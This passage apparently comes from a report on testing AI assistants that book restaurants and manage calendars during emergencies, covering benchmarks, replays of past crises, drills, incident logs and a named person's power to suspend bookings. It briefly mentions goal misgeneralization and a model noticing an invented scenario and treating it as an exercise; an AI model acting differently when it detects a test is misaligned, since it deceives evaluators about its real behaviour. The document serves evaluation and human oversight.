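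*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for calendar management. It uses year-long calendars for ten fictional professionals, with 1,040 conflicts between meetings that models must resolve by inferring each person's priorities from earlier decisions. With five overlapping events in each conflict, the best existing models, including GPT-5, chose wrongly 35% of the time, and they improved little over the year. Li and colleagues then trained a small model to keep and update notes on the user's priorities, which cut its error rate from 45% to 12%.

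That result is encouraging for ordinary weeks. But each person's priorities follow fixed rules all year, and the agent must accept exactly one event in every conflict. In an outbreak, the right answer might be to accept none of the events or to ask the user.

| Benchmark | What changes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | Messages and other events arrive during a task | A wider emergency that undermines many plans at once |
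| SimuHome | Devices alter the home as time passes | Events outside the home |
| PEARL's calendar test | New conflicts arrive through the year | Priorities that shift, and the choice to ask or hold |
| ToolMaze | Tools fail or return wrong output | A working tool whose action has become unwise |

*STALE* covers outdated memories, and the study of resumed conversations covers expired plans. A developer could combine parts of all these tests, but would still have to write the paired emergency scenarios.

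An assistant trained on changing scenarios still needs to be tested. After Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their scenarios, it completed 91% of the travel-planning tasks in the benchmark CostBench, up from 72%, but its adaptability score on Gaia2 stayed at zero.

### Replaying past emergencies

Tests should continue after release, because models, search tools and the world all change. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed systems for goal misgeneralization, though they add that detecting it doesn't show a developer how to retrain the system.

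Replaying a real emergency hour by hour is a useful test, but the model's training data may already include how it ended. Every current model was trained on text about COVID-19, so a replay of March 2020 can test whether an assistant uses what it learned in training, but not whether it would recognize something new. For that, the tester needs an emergency that began after the model's training ended. Official cutoffs are unreliable, so the tester should first turn search off and ask the model about the event. If it gives correct details too specific to be guesses, the replay is contaminated.

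Current web pages can also reveal the outcome to the assistant. A city's page about a flood, for example, may now include the date the water went down. The tester should use copies of pages saved at the time, block live search and set the assistant's clock to the hour being replayed. These copies are easiest to collect during an emergency, by saving official notices and a sample of restaurants' pages every hour.

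The scoring also has to avoid hindsight. If the city announced the closure at 6 pm on Thursday, a booking made at noon that day isn't an error just because the restaurant later closed. The tester should judge the booking by what a careful person could have known at noon, then check whether the assistant reviewed it that evening.

An invented emergency has no real outcome for the model to have already learned, but the model may detect that the city doesn't exist and treat the task as an exercise. Testing with both invented and real emergencies makes it less likely that a flaw in one kind of test will hide a failure.

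### Drills, incident logs and the power to suspend

Unlike a replay, a drill tests the provider's staff as well as the assistant. The provider could simulate a closure in one city on a Sunday night, using test accounts and a copy of the booking system so that no real restaurant gets a call. It should measure how long the alarm takes to reach someone, how long that person takes to suspend bookings, and how long it is before the last assistant stops. The drill should include thousands of simulated users who need answers at the same time, since a system that copes with ten requests may fail under a surge, as Waymo's did in San Francisco. It should also cover the restart, when assistants have to check old plans before resuming them.

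An incident log should let someone reconstruct each bad booking. For Alice's dinner, it would record the instruction, the memories the assistant used, the results and times of its lookups, the action it took and how the provider learned of the problem. The log should also include near misses, such as a table that a user cancels minutes after the assistant books it. These records reveal a lot about people's lives, so the provider should limit who can read them and delete them after a set period.

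Developers can turn each confirmed incident into a pair of test scenarios, one with the change and one without it. They should keep some pairs out of training, because an assistant trained on a case may pass it without having learned the general rule.

One named person on each shift should have the authority to suspend a class of actions, with a deputy if that person can't be reached. They shouldn't need permission from the team whose bookings would fall as a result. If nobody has this authority at 3 am, the provider may spend the first hours of an emergency looking for someone who does, while its assistants keep booking restaurant tables as if nothing had changed.
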